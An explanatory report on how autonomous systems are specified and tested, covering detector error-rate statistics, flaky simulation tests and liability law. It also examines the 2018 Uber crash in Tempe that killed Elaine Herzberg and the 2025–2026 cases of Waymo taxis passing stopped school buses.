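Nearly all these false challenges will become false alarms, because an object that the detector mistakes for a person, such as a boiler, cannot show a pass when the robot drives up and asks for one.

If the procurer will accept one false alarm in 50 patrols, with 200 looks per patrol, the detector may make one mistake in 50 × 200 = 10,000 looks. A detector that is right 99% of the time about empty scenes must therefore cut its error rate on them by a factor of 100.

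The developer must also show that it has. Suppose he tests the detector on scenes without people and it makes no mistakes at all. He wants enough trials, N, that a detector with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would have had at most a 5% chance of doing so well:

(1 − 0.0001)ᴺ ≤ 0.05, so N ≈ 30,000.

Engineers call this showing the rate with 95% confidence. They estimate the number of looks needed by dividing three by the rate they want to show. A single mistake would raise that number to about 47,000. The developer also needs a detector much better than the contract requires, because one that averages one mistake in 10,000 looks would fail the 30,000-look test 95% of the time. Even a detector ten times better would fail about a quarter of the time.

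The 80% detection rate for intruders takes far less work to demonstrate, because 80% is a modest target and the limit on false alarms applies to every look on every patrol. Detecting the intruder in all of 14 independent staged break-ins is enough for the same 95% confidence, since a robot with a detection rate of only 80% would do so with probability 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.044.

Smart and colleagues suggest collecting test data by having the robot follow a human guard for a few nights. The guard presses a button whenever he sees someone suspicious, and developers later check whether the software would have picked out the same people. At 200 looks per patrol and ten patrols a night, collecting 30,000 looks would take 15 nights, and they would count as 30,000 trials only if they were independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 30,000 pictures in under 17 minutes, but if it is pointing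 at one wall, they amount to little more than a single trial. Similarly, after 15 nights on the same route, the robot would have passed the same boiler 150 times, so the developer would know whether the detector could cope with that boiler but not much about how it would handle one in another factory.

Dependence between looks also limits the benefit of making the robot look twice. Two independent looks, each with a 1% false-positive rate, would both be wrong once in 10,000 times, the rate the procurer needs. But whatever makes a boiler look like a person in one image will probably do so in the next. If the second look repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the combined rate is 1 in 200, or one false alarm per patrol on average. Requiring two detections also makes it easier to miss people. If the detector recognises a real intruder on 90% of looks, it will do so twice running only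 81% of the time, barely above the 80% target.

### What the lists leave out

These calculations apply only to conditions like those in the tests. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) gives five reasons why engineers can never predict all the conditions an autonomous system will meet. People will invent new objects after the system goes into service. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money, sometimes relying on people nearby to help. Customers use successful systems in places the developers never considered. Conditions combine in too many ways to analyse. And attackers look for whatever the developers overlooked.

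Several of these apply even in a locked factory. At night, usually nobody is nearby to help a stuck robot. A burglar who learns that the robot checks for a radio tag will try to steal one. If the procurer lists just 20 conditions that can each be present or absent, such as moonlight or a second person, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. Testing each for one minute would take about two years.

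Marron and colleagues propose giving machines general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down", for situations that nobody listed. A factory vehicle that finds a large unknown object in its way could nudge the object to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. They point to motorists in Japan in 2011 who turned round when they met a tsunami wave, some probably just because the drivers ahead had.

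Rules like these would cover cases that no list contains, but the developer still has to match them to sensors. Marron and colleagues acknowledge that someone must separately define which readings count as "danger" or "not understood". These words are vaguer than "person" or "pass". The museum robot would not slow down in front of a portrait, because its face detector would report a face as usual and nothing would indicate a mistake. Marron and colleagues' advice on making the lists longer may be more useful for the guard robot. They suggest imagining the system in a harsher setting than its intended one, and asking colleagues to devise situations where it would fail.

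Components that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Suppose an intruder is standing beside a jacket that a worker left on a hook with a pass in the pocket. The person detector and tag reader both work correctly, detecting a person and a valid pass within ten feet. The robot then leaves the intruder alone because nothing in the specification links the pass to the person. Smart and colleagues describe a similar risk with the person outside the window. The software has to detect the person and work out that they are beyond the wall, so a small error in the robot's estimate of its own position could lead it to place a passer-by indoors.

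Testers can catch such failures only by running the whole system in a closed loop, in which each action changes what the system senses next. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) note that closed-loop simulation can reveal failures that testing neural networks one at a time misses. The scenario level of the guard-robot method has the same purpose. Grimm and colleagues expect developers to run most of those scenarios in simulation, though they consider simulation imperfect but better than nothing.

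### Simulated tests that give different results

A simulated test should at least be repeatable. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others when nothing has changed. Amini and colleagues looked for flaky tests in five combinations of simulator and driving software. They generated random scenarios, ran each ten times, and checked requirements such as staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles. The table gives the share of tests that both passed and failed, for the requirement with the highest share.

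| Simulator and driving software | Scenarios | Highest share of flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| BeamNG, built-in driver, lane keeping only | 1,000 | 1% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (a single network) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, full scenarios | 1,000 | 74% |

In one CARLA scenario, the car avoided a bicycle on one run and hit it on another. The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driving software, but the tests in the 1% row took place on a single-lane road with no other vehicles. Flakiness therefore depends heavily on how busy the scene is. A nearly empty factory might be closer to the 1% than the 74%, although none of these studies simulated one.

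Testers used to discard flaky results. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for example, reports that the researchers discarded the 1% to 5% of test cases that were flaky. Amini and colleagues give a good reason to keep them. Two of them watched videos of 40 flaky tests, each run ten times, and found only one with physically impossible events, in which the streets vanished from under the car. In the others, the car became unstable or behaved slightly differently from run to run. Some of these may be real failures that occur only with slightly unlucky timing, in which case discarding them would make the system look safer than it is.

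*Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports inconsistent results in 40 of 128 scenarios (31%) that were each run ten times in the CARLA simulator. In one, the car being tested met a red car at a four-way junction. Depending on the run, it passed safely, hit the red car, got stuck facing it, or got stuck and then pushed on into both the red car and a motorcyclist. None of 200 scenarios in another simulator, MetaDrive, gave inconsistent results.

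The 31% is not directly comparable with the figures from Amini and colleagues. Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as inconsistent if the number of violations changed between runs, even if the car failed every time. In their most variable scenario, the car drove through a street barrier on every run because of a software bug, and the simulator counted anything from zero to five collisions. They also used an old version of CARLA, and its developers say newer versions are more repeatable. MetaDrive's scenarios are simpler, with no pedestrians or cyclists. Still, MetaDrive shows that simulations can be fully repeatable, so some of the inconsistency in CARLA comes from how engineers built it.

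Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several causes. A simulator may run tasks in parallel and finish them in a different order each time. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the computer adds the numbers, and a tiny difference in a car's position can grow into a crash. Some simulators schedule events by the real clock, so a slow computer gives different results from a fast one. Many also rely on game engines, whose designers may have cared more about fast graphics than repeatability.

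The software being tested can itself make random choices. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a lift controller that assigns lifts using a partly random search, so its results vary even though the simulated building behaves identically each time. The paper's other case is a wheeled mobile robot, which is closer to the factory guard than a car is.

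Flakiness makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose the developer adds "track" and reruns the intruder scenario, and the robot now fails to raise the alarm. The new code may have broken something, or the scenario may already have been failing occasionally. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiments, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. But a scenario that fails on average once in 20 runs still has a 60% chance of passing all ten.

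*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes using two simulators and searching for failures that occur in both. This should filter out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but it may also filter out a real failure that only one of them models well enough to reproduce. It cannot reveal failures that depend on something missing from both.

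It is better to use repeated runs to estimate a rate, as with the person detector. If the robot fails a scenario in three runs out of ten, the developer has found a weakness and can check whether a repair reduces the failures. But the runs vary because of rounding errors and processor timing, not moonlight or people's behaviour, so the robot will not necessarily fail three times in ten in the factory.

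### Fault as a failure to test and inform

The word lists and test results also have a legal purpose. In American negligence law, people are at fault if they fail to take reasonable care against harm they could have foreseen. Grimm and colleagues say courts weigh the risk of harm against the burden of preventing it. Where nobody foresaw the harm, Smart and colleagues look for fault in what developers and procurers control: how much they test a robot, and what they tell each other and the end-users. A company can therefore be at fault for failing to discover a robot's limits, or for not telling others about the limits it knew.

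Suppose a factory worker is standing on a ladder. The robot's laser misses the ladder, and the robot knocks it over and injures her. If the developer never mentioned that the laser misses tall, thin objects, the developer is at fault. If the developer told the procurer, but the procurer did not tell the factory, the procurer is at fault. If the factory ignored clear instructions to keep ladders away from the robot, more of the blame falls on the factory. When a warning cannot realistically prevent the harm, Smart and colleagues say, the procurer must make the product safe in some other way or redesign it.

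Under strict liability, the injured worker would not have to show that anyone was at fault. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, argues for applying this rule to driverless cars, and Smart and colleagues quote his four reasons. First, people injured through no fault of their own deserve compensation. Second, the vehicle's creators can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Third, strict liability avoids expensive litigation over a fault that may be impossible to establish. Fourth, a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an unpredictable search for someone to blame.

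Smart and colleagues accept much of this. They call the arguments for strict liability compelling in certain contexts and present their own theory as another option, which courts, lawmakers and industry might find more attractive. The two approaches differ most when a robot causes harm in a condition that nobody could reasonably have listed. If everyone tested and informed properly, nobody is at fault under the education theory and the worker bears the loss, whereas under strict liability the manufacturer pays. As Marron and colleagues argue, such conditions will always arise, so the education theory has a serious weakness as a way of compensating victims.

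It has an advantage when several companies are involved. Vladeck himself notes that the most complex parts of a driverless car, such as its sensors and driving software, may come from someone other than the manufacturer. Records of what each company tested and disclosed would help a court decide how to divide the cost. They would be less useful if companies could satisfy the court with volume alone, such as 30,000 pictures of one wall or a simulation rerun until it passed. Smart and colleagues say more research is needed on which tests matter most and what counts as failing to test. Grimm and colleagues suggest that companies share their labelled test sets openly and add each new failure to them, much as standards for cribs and car seats have grown out of past accidents. A court could then ask whether a robot had passed the tests already known across the industry.

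The two approaches can also work together. The manufacturer could compensate the worker whether or not anyone was at fault, and then use the records to recover part of the money from a supplier that had kept quiet about the laser.

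## The 2018 Tempe crash and a pedestrian the software kept reclassifying

Just before ten o'clock on the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's logs. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) presents the conclusions, and the NTSB's separate *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software.

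The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports from evidence in suits for damages over the accidents they cover. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (FreightWaves, *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*).

### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself along a route that Uber had mapped in advance. The road was dry, the street lights were on and the speed limit was 45 mph. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

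The software classified every object that the radar, lidar and cameras detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then gave most objects a goal typical of their class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of driving along that lane. It predicted an object's path by combining this goal with the object's tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The table shows what the software computed for Herzberg, according to the NTSB.

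| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the lane to the left |
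| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer round her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency only then. It held back the brakes for one second, then sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had slowed slightly before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

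None of the paths the software predicted for Herzberg crossed the road. Even at the end, it detected the danger only from her current position.

### Losing her track

Each time the class changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. It treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

Her movement was very regular. Going by the lane widths in the report, she walked about nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.7 metres a second. A straight line through two of her positions a second apart would have shown her heading into the car's lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and at times in between, her classification had stayed the same just long enough for the software to build up a little history and predict movement. But it assigned her the wrong goal, travelling along a lane as vehicles and bicycles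 normally do, so it predicted that she would pass safely by the car.

Discarding an object's history when its class changes can make sense, because the change may mean that the software has confused two objects, such as a parked van and a cyclist coming out from behind it. The van's history would suggest that the cyclist was going to stay still. The rule works if classes seldom change, but the software changed Herzberg's class more than half a dozen times in about four seconds.

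A tiny change in an image can be enough to change an object's class. In a hypothetical example from Burton and colleagues, the score for "pedestrian" falls from 83% to 26% between two nearly identical frames, while the score for "road sign" rises to 67%. Uber's software had no class for road signs, so it would presumably have relabelled the walking person "other", dropped the object's history and predicted that it would stay still.

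Averaging the scores over the two frames would solve the problem in the hypothetical case. "Pedestrian" would average about 55%, while "road sign" could average no more than 42%, since it scored at most 17% in the first frame. Averaging might not have helped Herzberg, because the software never classed her as a pedestrian. The published logs give only the winning class at each moment, so they don't show how high "pedestrian" scored. Keeping her past positions regardless of class would have helped, because they showed where she was going even when the software kept changing her classification.

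Burton and colleagues mention plausibility checks as one way to rely less on a learned classifier. A check here could have flagged that the software classified a single object as a vehicle, then as unknown, then as a bicycle. Marron and colleagues' general rule, to slow down when you cannot understand what is happening, would have fitted this case well, provided engineers had defined repeated reclassification as a sign of not understanding.

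### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

Uber's software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk. There was a sensible reason for this too, because if the software predicted that everyone beside a road would step into it, the car would keep slowing down for people who were only walking along the pavement.

Arizona law also forbids pedestrians from crossing a road between neighbouring junctions with traffic lights except at a marked crosswalk. Signs on the central reservation of Mill Avenue told pedestrians not to cross there, and the nearest crosswalk was about 115 metres away. But the reservation had a decorative X of red brick that looked like a path. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash.

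The software's rule therefore reflected how people should behave more than how they do. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare them for it. Uber's cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Of the four kinds of failure, this was a semantic one, because the software's developers left out a behaviour that the people training the operators had considered.

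How much the missing goal contributed to the crash is less clear than news reports suggested. The NTSB writes that the software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk. But the same report says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, and could predict that they would cross if it classed them as pedestrians continuously and measured their speed. If so, the missing crosswalk explains why a pedestrian would have had no crossing goal, but not why the software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The changing classes probably did more harm, because they removed the measured movement that the software could have used to predict her crossing without that goal.

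### How much room the car had

The car was travelling at 44.3 mph when it first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. It covered about 350 feet (107 metres) in that time, according to the NTSB. When the software registered the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was slowing from 43 to 39 mph and had about 22 metres left.

British learner drivers memorise typical stopping distances, including reaction time. The method in The AA's *Stopping Distances* gives 120 feet at 40 mph and 175 feet at 50 mph, so about 146 feet (45 metres) at 45 mph. These distances may be too short. The British road safety charity Brake reports in *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* that drivers take an average of 1.5 seconds to react, whereas the official figures allow 0.67. The Independent's *Highway Code stopping distances ‘woefully short’ as drivers’ thinking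 time underestimated* gives distances based on the longer time, which imply about 61 metres at 45 mph.

By either standard, the car had plenty of room to stop when it first detected Herzberg, but by the time it detected the emergency, it had only half the shorter stopping distance left.

A computer does not need a driver's reaction time, so the braking distance alone is a fairer test of what was still possible. Police found that the SUV could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. At that rate, it could stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres. In theory, full braking at the moment of recognition might just have been enough, but brakes take a moment to build up force.

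### A second without braking

Uber's software limited braking to 0.71 g and limited how quickly braking could build up to 5 metres per second squared in each second. If avoiding a collision would take more than either limit allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. For one second it held back the brakes while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when it began.

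Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. Hard braking can cause the driver behind to run into the car. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed sudden braking.

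After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe. This is the hardest of Uber's rules to defend, because the software had already spent a second checking for a false alarm, and a slower impact is less likely to kill.

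The car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres while the software was waiting. A rough calculation suggests that even if it had started braking at once, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 0.71 g, longer than it had left. To stop short of her within both limits, it would have had to start braking about 42 metres away, 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

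Because the software discarded the history, it recognised the danger too late for gentle braking to prevent the crash. Because it was so late, the rule against sudden braking then applied. An engineer designing the braking delay could reasonably assume that the software would predict most people's paths in time and that an operator would handle the rest, while one designing the prediction could assume that the car would brake if a prediction was wrong.

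The SUV came with Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

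In these simulations, Volvo's brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software registered an emergency. Braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. However, Volvo assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which its pedestrian braking was meant to work. In a more independent check, the British organisation Thatcham Research drove a standard model of the same SUV at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Late recognition was therefore not necessarily fatal if the car braked hard immediately.

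### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards where she had put it 34% of the time. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it.

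Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found it much easier to see than footage from the car's cameras suggested. Herzberg becomes visible in the footage only about two seconds before the impact, which gives the impression that nobody could have seen her in time. In a police test, an officer driving the SUV could see a colleague in similar clothes from 194 metres away, though the officer had the advantage of driving at 5 mph and knowing what to look for.

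The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg at first, because the car was still coming out of a bend. But when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact, she was 74 metres away and in plain view. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. That distance supports their conclusion, as it exceeds even the 61 metres needed to allow for a slow reaction.

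Uber designed its testing to rely on a person monitoring the software, a task people do badly. People who monitor a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention, which researchers call automation complacency, and they get worse at catching failures as failures become rarer. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car.

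A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones from April 2017 to February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward*, Uber could not produce records showing if and when it had carried out phone checks. It also had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

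The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor assessment of risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against their complacency. It traced all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as a factor, and said methamphetamine may have impaired her judgment. The final factor was weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The state let companies test without applying for permission as long as someone was in the car.

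The software's limits appear in the findings mainly as risks that Uber should have managed. That is fair for a test programme, in which everyone expects the software to make mistakes, but the software's part in the crash was not small. Uber relied mainly on the operator to guard against such errors, yet the software was designed to leave emergencies to her without alerting her to them.

### What Uber changed

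Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had changed all the rules described above. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the one-second wait in stages and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact, and its braking could build up four times as fast. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

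Uber again put two people in each car, and a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also set up a separate safety department, and in 2020 it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*).

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. It reported that the software correctly classified Herzberg at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This shows that the sensors had collected enough information. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different person in a different place.

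Uber also told investigators that removing the wait had not led to more needless hard braking. But it was then testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. At 25 mph the typical stopping distance is about 17 metres, so the car would seldom need to brake hard, and doing so for a false alarm would be less dangerous. Uber had not yet tested whether the software could do without the wait at 45 mph.

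## Driverless taxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

Elaine Herzberg was crossing illegally, at a place where Uber's software gave pedestrians no crossing goal. Children getting off a school bus, by contrast, are legally protected, because drivers in the United States must stop when the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to do so. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. Waymo says none of the Austin cases involved a collision.

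### What "stop for a school bus" leaves open

Under Section 545.066 of the Texas Transportation Code, drivers who meet or overtake a school bus that has stopped for students must stop if the bus is showing its signals. They must wait until the bus moves off, its driver signals them to go, or the bus's signals turn off. The law is precise for a traffic rule, but a developer still has to settle several questions before a car can follow it.

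| Part of the rule | What the law says | What a developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which bus | A school bus that has stopped for students | Which shapes and sizes of vehicle to recognise as school buses |
| Which signals | The bus's visual signals | How long a strobing lamp can stay dark before it counts as off |
| Approaching from where | Meeting or overtaking the bus, from either direction | What to do when coming out of a side street next to it |
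| On what kind of road | No need to stop for a bus on a separate roadway | How to tell whether anything divides the road |
| Until when | The bus moves, its driver signals, or the signals end | What to do if a lorry hides the signals, or the lights go off before the arm folds back |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, needed its own definition when it investigated Waymo. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) requested information about cars that passed a bus while it was preparing to load or unload, doing so, or finishing, or whenever its stop arm was out. This includes a bus that has switched off its lights but not yet folded its arm. Under the Texas rule, that case could depend on whether the arm counts as a visual signal.

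Human drivers can settle most of these cases because they know the rule is there to protect children who may be about to cross, including some the driver can't see. So it makes sense for drivers to wait, whichever street they came from.

### A courtesy that overrode the rule

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced one group of violations to a conflict between two instructions. Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do, and the software was in wide use by mid-September. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the path while the school bus's lights were still flashing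 or its arm was still out.

By this account, the cars had detected the bus and had stopped or were stopping, but the software failed to apply the rule at a later stage, between prediction and planning. It had two reasonable instructions, to keep out of a bus's way as a courtesy and to wait for a stopped school bus as the law requires, and it could rank the courtesy above the legal duty. A human driver would see no conflict, because a bus that is letting children off doesn't need other cars to get out of its way.

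Waymo says the courtesy features were in the software before August but caused this behaviour only after the new release. The flawed ranking was therefore probably there already, and did no harm as long as the software seldom predicted that a waiting car would be in the bus's way. The engineers who changed the prediction method may have had no reason to think about school buses. In Grimm and colleagues' terms, this was a semantic failure, because nobody had specified which instruction took priority. It was probably also a testing failure, since the conflict appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old courtesy features.

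The incident that prompted the federal investigation took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm and crossing control arm extended. The crossing control arm is a bar at the front that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. A Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then turned slightly right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left across its front, and turned left again to drive down the road along its other side. It passed close to students getting off the bus.

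NHTSA does not say what the software had computed. The manoeuvre fits Waymo's explanation, because a car waiting at the front corner of a bus could well seem to be in the bus's way. It would also fit software that treated the bus as a parked obstacle to drive round. Waymo dates the first known case of the defect to the same day, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went on before the arm had folded back. This may have been a separate incident, because Waymo doesn't name the city and describes a car that slowed rather than stopped.

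### Violations before and after the fix

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that there had been similar incidents. That month, while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, Waymo's engineers found the conflict between avoiding obstruction and waiting for a school bus. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, avoiding obstruction no longer takes priority over waiting for the bus.

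The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) kept its own count of violations using cameras on its buses. A letter from its lawyers dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), listed 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A district spokesperson said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

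The five violations do not quite prove the lawyers' conclusion that the updates were clearly not working. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, the last of them three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Old software cannot explain an incident on 1 December, when a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

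| Period | Software | Violations recorded in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to early November 2025 | August release in wide use from mid-September | 14 |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Fix reaching the cars in stages | 5 |
| 18 November 2025 to late January 2026 | Fix on every affected car | 4 or 5 |

The counts in the last row are the totals that Blad and CBS News reported in January, minus 19. They cover six or seven school weeks, excluding about three weeks of holidays. At the earlier pace, there would have been about ten violations in that time. If nothing had changed, a count as low as four or five would have occurred by chance less than one time in ten. The figures therefore give some support to Waymo's claim of material improvement, but violations continued.

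On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had fixed the problem and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and that the manufacturer will remedy it. Waymo decided on 2 December to file one, and did so on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. It had installed the remedy more than three weeks before filing, and no car had to go to a workshop.

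### A question to an assistant in Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

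Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who gives driverless cars information or advice from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the bus's arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

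This mistake differed from the one Waymo had reported to NHTSA. The car had stopped and stayed where it was, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it drove on to get out of the bus's way. It queried a person about the fact the rule depended on, and the person got it wrong. Smart and colleagues would call this a syntactic failure if a machine had misidentified the signals.

The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's answer or described what the assistant could see. The three cars that passed between the bus and the Waymo car may have briefly hidden the signals. A strobing lamp is also dark part of the time, although that would not hide a stop arm. The wording may have contributed too, because it combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a bare "No" does not show which the assistant was denying.

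The NTSB also does not say whether the car's own software still detected the stop arms when the car moved off. If it did, Waymo had let one word from an assistant outweigh the sensors. Otherwise, the perception stage had failed too, leaving the assistant as the only check. The law firm Reyes Law argues that the assistant is in effect a decision-maker who can override the car's cautious defaults. That describes what happened on 12 January better than the official definition, under which remote assistants only provide information or advice. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or an assistant could decide to drive on despite a stopped school bus.

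### Why violations outlasted the fix

Waymo's remedy could have completely fixed the conflict with priority vehicles and still left many of the violations, because that conflict was only one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to that defect, all from between 25 September and 14 November. Austin sends a vehicle's owner a notice for each violation, so if all 19 of the early violations led to citations, at least seven had another cause. Waymo's engineers were also investigating an increased rate of violations, which implies that there had been some before the increase. Atlanta's schools count violations from May 2025, three months before the August release.

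Trouble recognising the signals may have been another cause. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met the Austin district in December to review data on light patterns and conditions around school buses. The Texas Tribune (2026) writes that the apparent aim was to make the cars better at recognising buses. By then Waymo had changed the planning on every affected car, but better planning can't make a car wait for flashing lights it doesn't register. The buses also differ. The one on 12 January was a 2025 Thomas Built, while a bus that a Waymo car passed two days later was a 2023 International on a special-needs route.

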